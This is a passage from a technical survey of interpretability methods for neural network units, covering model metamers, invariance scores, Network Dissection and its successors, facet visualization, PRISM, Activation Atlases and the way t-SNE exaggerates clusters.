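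Some units in VGG-19 responded to a repeating texture, such as a grid of dark lines, wherever the lines fell within the patch. This is phase invariance, as in the complex cells of the visual cortex. To measure it, Cadena and colleagues synthesised a texture twice as large as the region that feeds the unit, choosing the pixels so that crops from anywhere in the texture would excite the unit. They divided the average activation on these crops by the average activation on the separately synthesised images. A ratio near 1 means position hardly matters. Other units responded only to a shape in a fixed place, but still responded when the shape was slightly distorted.

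Units in a copy of VGG-19 with random weights were much less invariant, so these invariances came from training. But the early layers of ResNet-50, which was trained on the same photographs to a comparable accuracy, contained almost no phase-invariant units. Two networks can therefore perform similarly on photographs while their units are invariant to different changes in the image.

An ordinary photo collection might hint at phase invariance if it happened to contain the same texture at several offsets, whereas the synthetic batch is designed to cover them. However, the term for natural images pulls the search towards pictures that people find plausible, so the search may miss invariances to changes that lead far away from such pictures.

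### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) deliberately left that term out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In human vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound.

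To make a metamer, the researchers ran a photograph $x_0$ through the network and recorded the activations $h_\ell(x_0)$ at a chosen stage $\ell$. They then started from random noise $x$ and changed its pixels step by step to shrink the distance between $h_\ell(x)$ and $h_\ell(x_0)$. The procedure did not require $x$ to look like anything recognizable. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of two random natural images match each other, and if the network put it in the same class as the photograph.

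People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten image networks in the first experiments, people easily recognised metamers from early stages, but recognition fell stage by stage and was close to chance at the last ones. Many late metamers looked like noise. Two speech networks showed the same pattern, as did image networks trained without labels. The quality of the match did not predict how well people recognised a metamer, so poor matching does not explain the pattern.

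Training a network to resist adversarial changes (alterations that change its answer but are too small for people to notice) made its metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Adding a preference for smooth images during synthesis also helped, but less. Feather and colleagues see this as a reason to avoid such preferences, which make the pictures more natural and so hide how much the network's invariances differ from people's.

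Metamers pose a serious problem for interpreting top examples. A metamer produces nearly the same activations as the original photograph in all of a stage's units. If a photograph of a dog is among the nine images that most strongly activate one of those units, its metamer should activate that unit almost as strongly, even though a person might describe the metamer as static.

No search through ordinary photographs would find this metamer, because nobody takes such pictures. Adding random static to the probe set would not help either, because a random setting of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image has practically no chance of matching the activations produced by a particular dog image. The metamer matches only because the program tuned its pixels to that network. Ready-made metamers would not be a general solution, since Feather and colleagues found that other networks mostly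 failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard network. Each network seems to have invariances of its own.

Passing the metamer test proves little, because a network that simply copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers but no invariance.

### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods require less knowledge of the network or of the form its invariance takes. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, for example, uses an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients, to adjust 4,096 numbers that an image generator turns into a picture. The algorithm favours pictures that are far from a reference image but keep the unit's activation close to its original value. The method could therefore work on brain cells, for which nobody can compute a gradient.

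The researchers applied the method to 77 output units of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. The resulting pictures differed more from the reference, pixel for pixel, than shifted, rotated or rescaled copies did, but they changed the activation much less than the most extreme copies. The activation still fell by 34% on average. Cadena and colleagues allowed an average drop of only 10%, and by that standard few of these pictures would count as invariant.

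The results also depended on how the search measured difference. Measuring distance in pixels produced mainly changes in brightness and contrast, measuring it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and measuring it in a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. Because the generator had learned from natural images, this search too is unlikely to find the noise-like metamers.

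Other recent work scores whole layers. The motivation is an ambiguity in unit scores. When a unit stops firing because the image has rotated, the network may have lost the pattern, or other units may have taken over. A layer is equivariant if its activations change in a regular way that preserves the information. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, write this as

$$f(T(x)) \approx M f(x)$$

where $f$ is the layer, $T$ the change to the image and $M$ a fixed linear map. Invariance is the special case in which $M$ leaves the activations where they were. Their method produces a score between 0 and 1 for each property.

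Lin and colleagues rotated images by up to 15 degrees, shifted them by up to 5% and rescaled them by up to 10%. In ResNet-101, equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, while invariance reached 0.14. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, invariance stayed between about 0.03 and 0.06 throughout. These scores may understate the transformer's invariance, because they exclude the class token, a separate element that belongs to no patch and that a standard vision transformer uses to classify the image.

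They also found that training on randomly transformed copies of the images raised both scores. In the deepest layer of a smaller ResNet, invariance was 0.41 with these copies and 0.28 without them.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, object that the equivariance score of Lin and colleagues drops for networks that are equivariant by design but in which a rotation also mixes the channels. They instead measure whether the activations for the original and rotated images determine each other exactly, whatever rule connects them. For example, turning an image upside down flips the sign of a vertical-edge filter's output. A measure that tests whether the output rotates with the image gives a large error, but each output still determines the other, so their measure gives a perfect 1.

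Calculating this exactly is feasible only for tiny cases, such as all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues compare the pattern of similarities among a layer's responses to a set of images before and after the images are rotated. If the responses to two photographs are similar, the responses to their rotated copies should be equally similar. A layer that ignores rotation and one that records it faithfully can both produce a perfect result, so this measure cannot establish invariance.

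In both studies, the researcher still has to choose the image changes, and neither study gives a score for a single unit. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) moves further from units and examines the answers of models that handle both images and text. It tests whether such a model recognises that an image and its rotated or rescaled copy show the same thing, and whether it can name the change. To find out whether a particular unit ignores rotation, a researcher would still have to rotate the images that activate it most strongly and count how often it still responds, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did.

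## Network Dissection: matching units to labelled images

Goodfellow and colleagues could score a unit's invariance without knowing what the unit detects. To learn what it detects, researchers still had to look at its top images and judge what they share, which is slow for a network with thousands of units and leaves room for disagreement. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automates this judgment with a probe set of images whose individual pixels are labelled. A program finds the label that best matches the places where a unit fires.

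Network Dissection's probe set, Broden, merges five existing image collections and covers 1,197 concepts: objects, scenes, parts of objects, textures, materials and 11 colours. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) gave its size as 63,305 images in a talk on *Network Dissection*. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover whole images. The average object label appears in 491 images and the average scene label in 38.

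### From a feature map to a score

For each unit, here a feature map in a convolutional network, the program takes these steps:

1. Run every image in the set through the network and collect the unit's activation at every position.
2. Set a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image. A map may be only 13 by 13, so the program fills in the values between grid points by interpolation.
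4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.
5. Compare this mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that have the label $c$, and repeat for every concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

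Suppose a unit's masks contain 1,000 pixels in total, a concept's masks contain 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both. The union has 1,000 + 1,500 − 500 = 2,000 pixels, so the score is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25.

The sums run over the whole dataset, leaving out only images with no labels of the concept's type. A unit therefore loses points for every dog it misses as well as for everything else it fires on. Nine top patches can't reveal the missed dogs. The masks also help with confounds such as the bird on the branch, because a unit that fires on the branch will have a mask that overlaps the branch. (The separation is imperfect, since a unit deep in the network receives input from a large area and may fire at the branch because of the bird beside it.)

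Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. In the example above, 97 shared pixels would be enough, so more than 90% of the unit's mask could lie on something else. But the threshold is still well above chance. If 1,000 pixels are the top 0.5%, the set has 200,000 pixels, and a randomly placed mask would share about 7.5 of them with the concept, for a score of 0.003. A detector is therefore a unit whose strongest responses overlap the concept much more than chance would predict, and it may respond to plenty of other things. If several concepts pass, the unit gets only the label with the highest score, so the others go unreported. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

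The score also depends on how much of the dataset a concept covers. If a concept covers 25,000 of the 200,000 pixels, a mask of 1,000 pixels can score at most 1,000 / 25,000 = 0.04, even if it lies entirely on the concept. A looser threshold makes the masks larger and so favours larger concepts. In a longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe two units that detect paintings and horses at the 0.5% threshold. At looser thresholds, the best label for both was the colour brown. For each unit, the first label may be correct for its strongest responses and brown for its weaker ones.

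The researchers checked the labels for an AlexNet trained to classify places. They showed people 15 top images per unit, with the active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases written by people | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Labels from Network Dissection | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

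These percentages cover only units that people had already interpreted, such as 194 of the 256 in layer 5. The labels do worst in layer 1, where Broden's colours and textures can describe only a minority of the units. The raters also saw only top images, so they couldn't judge whether a label fits the rest of a unit's responses.

### Layers and training

Detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers of AlexNet, while layer 5 had more detectors for objects and parts. This supports the progression that Zeiler and Fergus saw in their patches, and the comparison no longer depends on one viewer's judgement. In a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, 81 of the 256 units in layer 5 were object detectors, for 40 different objects. The training labels named only the type of place, such as "kitchen" or "coast", so the network learned to detect cars and roads without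 being given labels for them.

Bau and colleagues compared networks by how many different concepts the units in a layer detect, which they call the number of unique detectors. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on places had more than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a place requires recognising several objects in it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count favours layers with many units. Dividing it by the number of units puts VGG first.

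The training task also affected which detectors a network had. Networks trained without human labels, for example by restoring the colours of grey photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colour-restoring network had almost no colour detectors, since it received only grey images. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many units match a nameable concept.

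Zhou and colleagues also retrained an ImageNet network on places and tracked how its units' labels changed. Of the 256 units in layer 5, 139 kept their label. One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. Most of the units that changed took on a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour, which suggests that a unit labelled "dog", for example, can rely on a simpler visual property that the label doesn't describe.

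### Are single neurons special?

Szegedy and colleagues compared top images for single neurons and random directions, and doubted that single neurons are special. If they were right, there would be little reason to study neurons one at a time. Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons are special by multiplying the 256 activations in layer 5 of AlexNet by a random rotation matrix $Q$, which replaced them with 256 random mixtures. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it by multiplying by $Q^{\top}$.

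The fully rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above, starting from a network with 50.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones, so the rotation made the layer's units match fewer human concepts with almost no loss of accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues probably disagree with Szegedy and colleagues because the two groups judged directions differently. Zhou's group found that the top images for a random mixture could look highly consistent even when its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. One such mixture seemed to detect heads, but a few top images can look coherent even if a direction misses most heads.

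The test shows that AlexNet's neurons match human concepts better than random directions do. Other directions may match better still, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for them.

### Concepts missing from the labels

The main objection to Network Dissection is that it can only match a unit to a concept that somebody has labelled. A unit that reliably detects something absent from Broden counts as uninterpretable. Bau and colleagues admit this, and the longer paper gives the corner of a room as an example. A unit can also be too specific to match a label well. For example, one that detects the legs of wooden stools would score poorly for "chair". The number of detectors found therefore depends on which concepts are labelled as well as on the network.

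If the labels don't include a concept, a unit that detects it can also get a wrong label instead of none. People described one unit in AlexNet as detecting horizontal lines, but the program labelled it "crosswalk".

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the labels depend on the probe set. They took a ResNet18 trained on places and ran Network Dissection twice, once with images and labels from ADE20k and once with those from Pascal, both of which are part of Broden. They compared the labels of 123 neurons that passed the 0.04 cut-off with both. Four of them were:

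| Neuron | Label and score with ADE20k | Label and score with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | TV, 0.086 |

The labels for neuron 9 agree in substance, but those for the other three do not. About half of the 123 neurons received very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix), although the network stayed the same.

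Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that these neurons were not simply polysemantic, because only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both concepts. But this check can miss a polysemantic neuron. If a neuron's mask has 1,000 pixels and the collection contains only 30 pixels of horse, the neuron can fire on every one of them and still score only 0.03 for "horse". Some concepts are much rarer in one collection than in the other. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Some of the 69 neurons may therefore detect both concepts, with each collection revealing only one.

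The researchers recommend a probe set that resembles the training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest keeping the network's features, retraining only its last layer to reproduce the network's own predictions on the probe images, and checking how often the new predictions match the originals. They matched 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so neither collection fully represents the training data.

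They also asked people to guess which of four classes a network had predicted for a picture. People given explanations built from eight labelled concepts were right 64.8% of the time, and people given ten example images 60.0%, but the results varied so much between participants that the difference means little. The explanations concerned whole classes instead of units, but the result is still a reason to doubt that labels convey much more than the images do.

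### Labelling without a fixed list

In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, which assigns a concept to each pixel. This removed the need to label the probe images by hand, but units could still be matched only to concepts the segmentation model had learned.

*CLIP-Dissect* removes both the pixel labels and the fixed vocabulary. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which can score how well any text fits any image. The user supplies unlabelled images and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. For unit $k$ with top images $B_k$, the program looks for the word $t$ with the highest value of

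$$\log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The first term is high if, according to CLIP, the word fits all the top images. The second term lowers the score of words, such as "object", that fit the top images of most units, and $\lambda$ sets how much. The final method uses a softened version of this formula and the top 100 images.

The researchers tested the method on the output neurons of a classifier, whose correct labels are the class names. With ImageNet's class names as the word list, it labelled 95% of the neurons correctly using ImageNet's validation images, 70.5% using Broden's images and 46.2% using CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. The choice of images therefore still affects the labels, which is the problem Ramaswamy and colleagues raised. But even with CIFAR-100, which contains no birds, the method named the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. Network Dissection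 would label none of these correctly, because it cannot match a unit to a concept that never appears in the images.

CLIP-Dissect loses information about location because it averages a unit's activation over the whole image. If every cow in the probe set stands on grass, the method can't determine whether a unit responds to the cow or the grass, which a pixel mask could show.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, bring back the masks without human labels by using a segmentation model that accepts any list of concepts, though the user still has to think of the concepts. They then compute the IoU as before. They also allow combinations such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", which can describe a polysemantic unit, and they label five ranges of activation separately, so weaker responses get their own description. For 512 neurons of a ResNet18,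 the average IoU in the highest range was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. Because the two scores are measured against different masks, the higher one doesn't prove that the resulting labels are better, but it suggests that dropping the human labels loses little.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose concepts for a unit. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. From these names and their scores, the language model proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the three highest-scoring ones. In one case, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more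 strongly. On average, 25% of the concepts that LINE found were missing from the standard vocabularies.

LINE thus needs no fixed list and, after the first step, no longer depends on which photographs somebody collected. It depends instead on what the language model can propose and the generator can draw. It also favours whatever produces the highest average activation, so it may overlook a unit's weaker roles, much as a display of top images does.

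*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) proposes giving the labelling model contrasting examples as well. It applies this to ResNet units and to SAE features of CLIP, and includes a medical test on images of skin lesions. The idea is sensible because contrasting examples can rule out a wrong label, as the dog on the beach did for the invented grass unit.

### Which labels are better?

Zaigrajew and colleagues report that LINE beats three earlier methods, including CLIP-Dissect, on AUC, the probability that a picture of the concept activates the unit more than a control picture does. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect 0.87.

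However, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which compares 19 evaluation methods in a common framework, finds that AUC fails basic sanity checks and is unreliable on its own. One reason is that AUC can give a high score to a label that is far too narrow. If a unit fires on all dogs, pictures of dalmatians will almost always activate it more than the control pictures, so the label "dalmatian" gets an AUC close to 1. IoU would penalise this label. If the unit's mask covers exactly the 1,000 dog pixels and only 50 of them are dalmatian, "dog" scores 1 and "dalmatian" scores 0.05.

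Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well each label predicts a unit's activation across images, by correlating the activation with a separate model's estimate of how well the label fits each image. LINE did best on the ImageNet networks, but an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, did better on both networks trained on places. The average correlation was below 0.1 for every method and network, so even the best labels accounted for very little of the variation in a unit's activation.

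Human raters can judge the labels instead, but they need to see more than the top images that Bau and colleagues showed theirs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) presents a way to do this that cuts the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720. Its study, which predates LINE, compared five labelling methods. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, did best by a sizeable margin.

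## Arranging the images: facets of a unit and the Activation Atlas

The images that activate a unit most strongly can be of several kinds, such as the dog faces and arrays of dots that activated one R-CNN unit. A list ranked only by activation mixes these kinds together. Grouping similar images separates them, and the size of each group gives a rough idea of how common that kind is.

Researchers usually group the images by the activations of a whole layer, because the unit's own activation is a single number and may be 9.0 for both a dog and a pattern of dots. The layer's activations can differ widely between the two, which makes the groups useful for finding invariances. If dogs and dots form separate groups but activate the unit equally, the unit ignores a difference that appears in the rest of the layer's activations.

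### Ten kinds of bell pepper

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call the different kinds of image that activate a unit its facets, and they set out to synthesise one image for each. Synthesis from random noise usually arrived at the same picture whatever the noise, and that picture often mixed fragments of several facets, such as red and green peppers. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the noise with starting images made from real photographs:

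1. Gather images. For an output neuron, such as the one for "bell pepper", take all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the class. For a hidden unit, take the 1,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that activate it most.
2. Run each image through the network (a close relative of AlexNet) and record the activations of one layer. For output neurons this is the layer just below the output, which gives 4,096 numbers per image.
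3. Reduce the 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the images vary most.
4. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, a program that places similar images near each other on a flat map.
5. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means. This program places ten centres, assigns every image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its images, and repeats.
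6. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
7. Start the synthesis from each average.

The ten pictures for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. The pictures for the "movie theater" neuron show rows of seats and the front of the building by day and by night. Some of the pictures for "grocery store" resemble rows of fruit, and the network classified two of them more confidently as custard apples and figs than as a grocery store.

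The pepper clusters provide limited evidence about the neuron. The 1,300 photographs were selected because people had labelled them "bell pepper", so the clusters mainly reflect the kinds of pepper that people photograph. The synthesis is meant to show that the neuron responds to each kind, but the starting image affects the result. A search that begins with green pixels is likely to end with a green pepper even if colour doesn't affect the neuron's response.

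One of the ten clusters contained stuffed peppers, and the method failed to reproduce them. In a separate test, the search also turned stuffed and cut-open peppers into whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the neuron may not respond to the stuffing, or that whole peppers are so much more common in the training data that the search tends to produce them. One could test this by covering the stuffing in the real photographs and checking whether the neuron's activation changes.

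The neuron responds to red, yellow and green peppers, but it may still depend on a pepper having one of those colours. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, tested how much a different network, GoogLeNet, depends on colour by turning ImageNet's validation photographs grey. Precision, the share of images assigned to a group that really belong to it, fell by 43 percentage points for vegetables and 60 for fruits.

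### Hidden units and the number of facets

Nguyen and colleagues also synthesised facets for hidden units. In layers 1 and 2 the facets hardly differed. From layer 3 upwards they differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of object. This agrees with the growing variety that Zeiler and Fergus saw in their patches. But Nguyen and colleagues picked these units by hand to show varied facets, so we can't tell from them how typical the units are.

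One unit in layer 6 produced an image that looks like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may detect "something underwater". Alternatively, the clusters may have mixed different kinds of images, and using more clusters would have separated the animals. The researchers tried the deconvnet and a related method but could not decide between these explanations. An underwater photograph with no animal or diver in it would be informative, as the bare lawn was for the invented grass unit.

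A general weakness of the method is that the number of clusters must be chosen in advance. If that number is ten, k-means will split a unit's single facet into ten clusters, or mix several facets in each cluster if the unit has thirty. Nguyen and colleagues set the number by hand and describe finding the true number of facets as an open question.

Even a good starting image does not guarantee a picture of the right facet. For some hidden units, the search started from average images as different as a photocopier and a truck and still produced a yellow dog. When the researchers started from a blend of two photographs from different clusters, the result usually resembled one facet or the other rather than a mixture. This suggests that the activation has separate peaks for separate facets, and that the search climbs whichever peak is easiest to reach from where it starts.

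### Grouping without a flat map

Nguyen and colleagues clustered the images by their positions on the t-SNE map, so any error in the map carries over into the facets. Alsallakh and colleagues found subclasses without a map. For every pair of images in a class, they calculated how strongly the layer's responses correlate. They then reordered the table of correlations so that similar images sit next to each other. Subclasses appear as square blocks along the diagonal, and for "mushroom" the blocks corresponded to different types, such as red mushrooms. Because the table keeps the correlation for each pair, a viewer can check how distinct two blocks are. However, a table for 1,300 images has 1.69 million entries, which is hard to take in at a glance.

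Godi, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries*, group parts of images instead of whole ones. For each photograph in a class, their program looks for a small set of pixels that makes the network reject the class when they are blurred. A penalty on each mask value $m(u)$,

$$|1 - m(u)|\,m(u),$$

is zero only if the value is exactly 0 or 1, so it pushes the program to either select a pixel or leave it alone. The program then matches the selected regions across all pairs of photographs and clusters the ones that match. The clustering method, affinity propagation, determines the number of clusters itself, although its one setting influences the result. Godi and colleagues call each cluster a visual summary. For "robin" in AlexNet, the summaries showed the head, the body and the legs.

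The regions come from an experiment on each photograph, so they are parts that affect the network's answer. This is an advantage over clustering whole images, where a group may form because of a background that the unit ignores. However, the summaries describe how a network recognises a class, and would need a different objective to describe one hidden unit.

Godi and colleagues asked 50 people to name the summaries of 18 ImageNet classes and measured their disagreement from 0 (identical sets of words) to 1 (no words in common). Disagreement ranged from 0.01 for jeans to 0.68 for the saxophone, so people named the parts in some classes much more consistently than in others.

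Godi and colleagues also compared four networks. The average number of summaries per class rose from 5 for AlexNet to 6.33 for ResNet50, with VGG16 and GoogLeNet in between, and accuracy rose in the same order, from 57.1% to 76.2%. They conclude that better networks recognise more distinguishing patterns. They may be right, but the two orders would agree by chance one time in 24, and a network whose regions are merely easier to match would also produce more clusters.

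### Clusters of text

The same idea works for language models, with text excerpts in place of photographs. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 excerpts for each unit, spread evenly over the top 1% of its activations, so that they include weaker responses that a list of the top 20 would leave out. A separate language model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and k-means sorts the excerpts into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then receives the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster, with the most active words marked, and briefly describes what they share.

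One unit in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, had previously been labeled "possibly monosemantic", meaning that it seemed to respond to one concept. PRISM produced separate descriptions for it, including quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

PRISM also always makes five clusters, but Kopf and colleagues check whether that is too many by measuring how similar the five descriptions are to one another. A unit that responds only to units of time gets nearly the same description five times, which shows that it has one facet. They have no such check for a unit with more than five facets.

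To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues generated new texts that fit each one and calculated the AUC from the unit's activations on these and on control texts. For GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that produces one description per unit. The comparison favours PRISM, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. When they used descriptions of other units instead, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average across all five of PRISM's own descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as the older method.

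The fairest comparison is therefore between 0.85 and 0.65, since both are the best of five. It shows that the descriptions contain information about the unit. But a description can get a high AUC even when it is far too narrow, and a description of one cluster out of five is likely to be narrow. The advantage also disappeared for SAE features. On features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, the best of five scored 0.54 and a rival method scored 0.58, with overlapping margins of error.

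Nguyen and colleagues clustered images by their activations in the network under study, whereas PRISM clusters texts using a separate model. If GPT-2 XL responds similarly to two texts because of something unrelated to their meaning, such as punctuation, PRISM may put them in different clusters and report two concepts where the unit detects one.

### The Activation Atlas

Methods for finding facets examine one unit at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out that neurons rarely act alone. They compare neurons to letters, which reveal much less about a language than its words do. They therefore mapped the combinations of activations that occur in a whole layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet).

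To make the Activation Atlas, researchers ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network. From each image they kept the layer's activations at one random position away from the edges, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. UMAP, a program similar to t-SNE, then arranged the million lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together.

A million dots are no easier to interpret than a million images, so Carter and colleagues drew a grid over the map and averaged the activations within each cell. They then synthesised an image for every cell. If $v$ is the average and $h$ the activations that the synthetic image produces, the program adjusts the image to increase

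$$(h \cdot v)\left(\frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)^{n}.$$

The first factor grows when the image produces strong activations in roughly the right combination. The fraction in the second factor is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $v$. It equals 1 only if the neurons are active in exactly the right proportions, and raising it to a higher power $n$ penalizes deviations from those proportions more heavily. Each cell also shows the name of the class that its activations support most, estimated from how quickly each class's score would rise if the activations increased.

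The atlas combines the dataset-centric and network-centric approaches. The photographs determine which combinations of activations appear, where they go on the map and how common they are, but the viewer sees only synthetic images. These images avoid the ambiguity of the bird on the branch, but each one portrays an average of the activations in its cell. If a cell contains two kinds of activation, their average may be a combination that no photograph produced.

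In a middle layer, one corner of the atlas shows eyes, fur and noses. Below these, the images change from animals' backs to legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then to bare ground, and gradually to beaches and water. Other regions show text, people, and fruit arranged mostly by colour. Comparing layers shows how the network combines simpler patterns. In the middle layer, separate cells for sand and water both support the class "sandbar", while in the last layer a single cell combines them.

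### The baseball and the grey whale

Carter and colleagues also made smaller atlases from only the activations that contribute to a chosen class. To compare "grey whale" with "great white shark", they arranged groups of activations from one side to the other by how much more each group supported one class than the other. One synthetic image on the shark side seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. In the last layer, the same pattern supported several classes of ball, most strongly "baseball".

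This led to the odd prediction that a picture of a baseball should make a whale look more like a shark to the network. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the answer changed to "baseball". Apparently the small ball added enough of the shared pattern to make the shark the top answer, while the large one also added enough other evidence for a baseball.

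The researchers found similar patches for other pairs of classes. The atlas suggested that the network used a pattern associated with steam locomotives to recognise a scuba diver's air tank, and that it treated noodles as evidence for "wok" over "frying pan". For each pair, the researchers tested ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 40% of images, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for the patch. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the effect did not come merely from covering part of the picture.

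This is stronger evidence than a display of top examples, because the researchers formed a hypothesis from the atlas and then tested it on new inputs. ImageNet photographs of whales are unlikely to contain baseballs, so searching the strongest images for "great white shark" would probably never have found the effect. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs of classes do not yield such patches and that they tested only one network. The experiment does not prove that the stitching is responsible, since a baseball is also white and round. A plain white ball of the same size would have been a useful control.

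### What a flat map preserves

t-SNE and UMAP reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so they cannot preserve all the distances. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that such methods try to keep each point's nearest neighbours close, whatever the original distances were. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters are more compact.

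The formula for t-SNE shows what gets lost. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the activations for images $i$ and $j$, the program calculates how strongly $i$ counts $j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each image, so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points until their closeness on the map matches these values as well as possible.

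Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels, so the values of $p_{j|i}$ and the map stay the same. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that a map with clearly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation.

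They measure separation with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. It is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and 0 if there is no separation. In an invented example, the squared distance is 1 within clusters and 9 between them, and $C$ is 1,000:

| | Original data | After adding 1,000 |
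|---|---|---|
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 31.64 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 31.76 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.004 |

The two datasets produce the same t-SNE map. In the first, images in different clusters are three times as far apart as images in the same cluster, and in the second they are only 0.4% further apart. A dataset like the second arises if every image has peculiarities that no other image shares, since these add a similar amount to every distance. Bergam and colleagues note that ignoring this extra distance can help filter out noise. A gap on the map can therefore reflect a real grouping, but its width does not measure how different the groups are.

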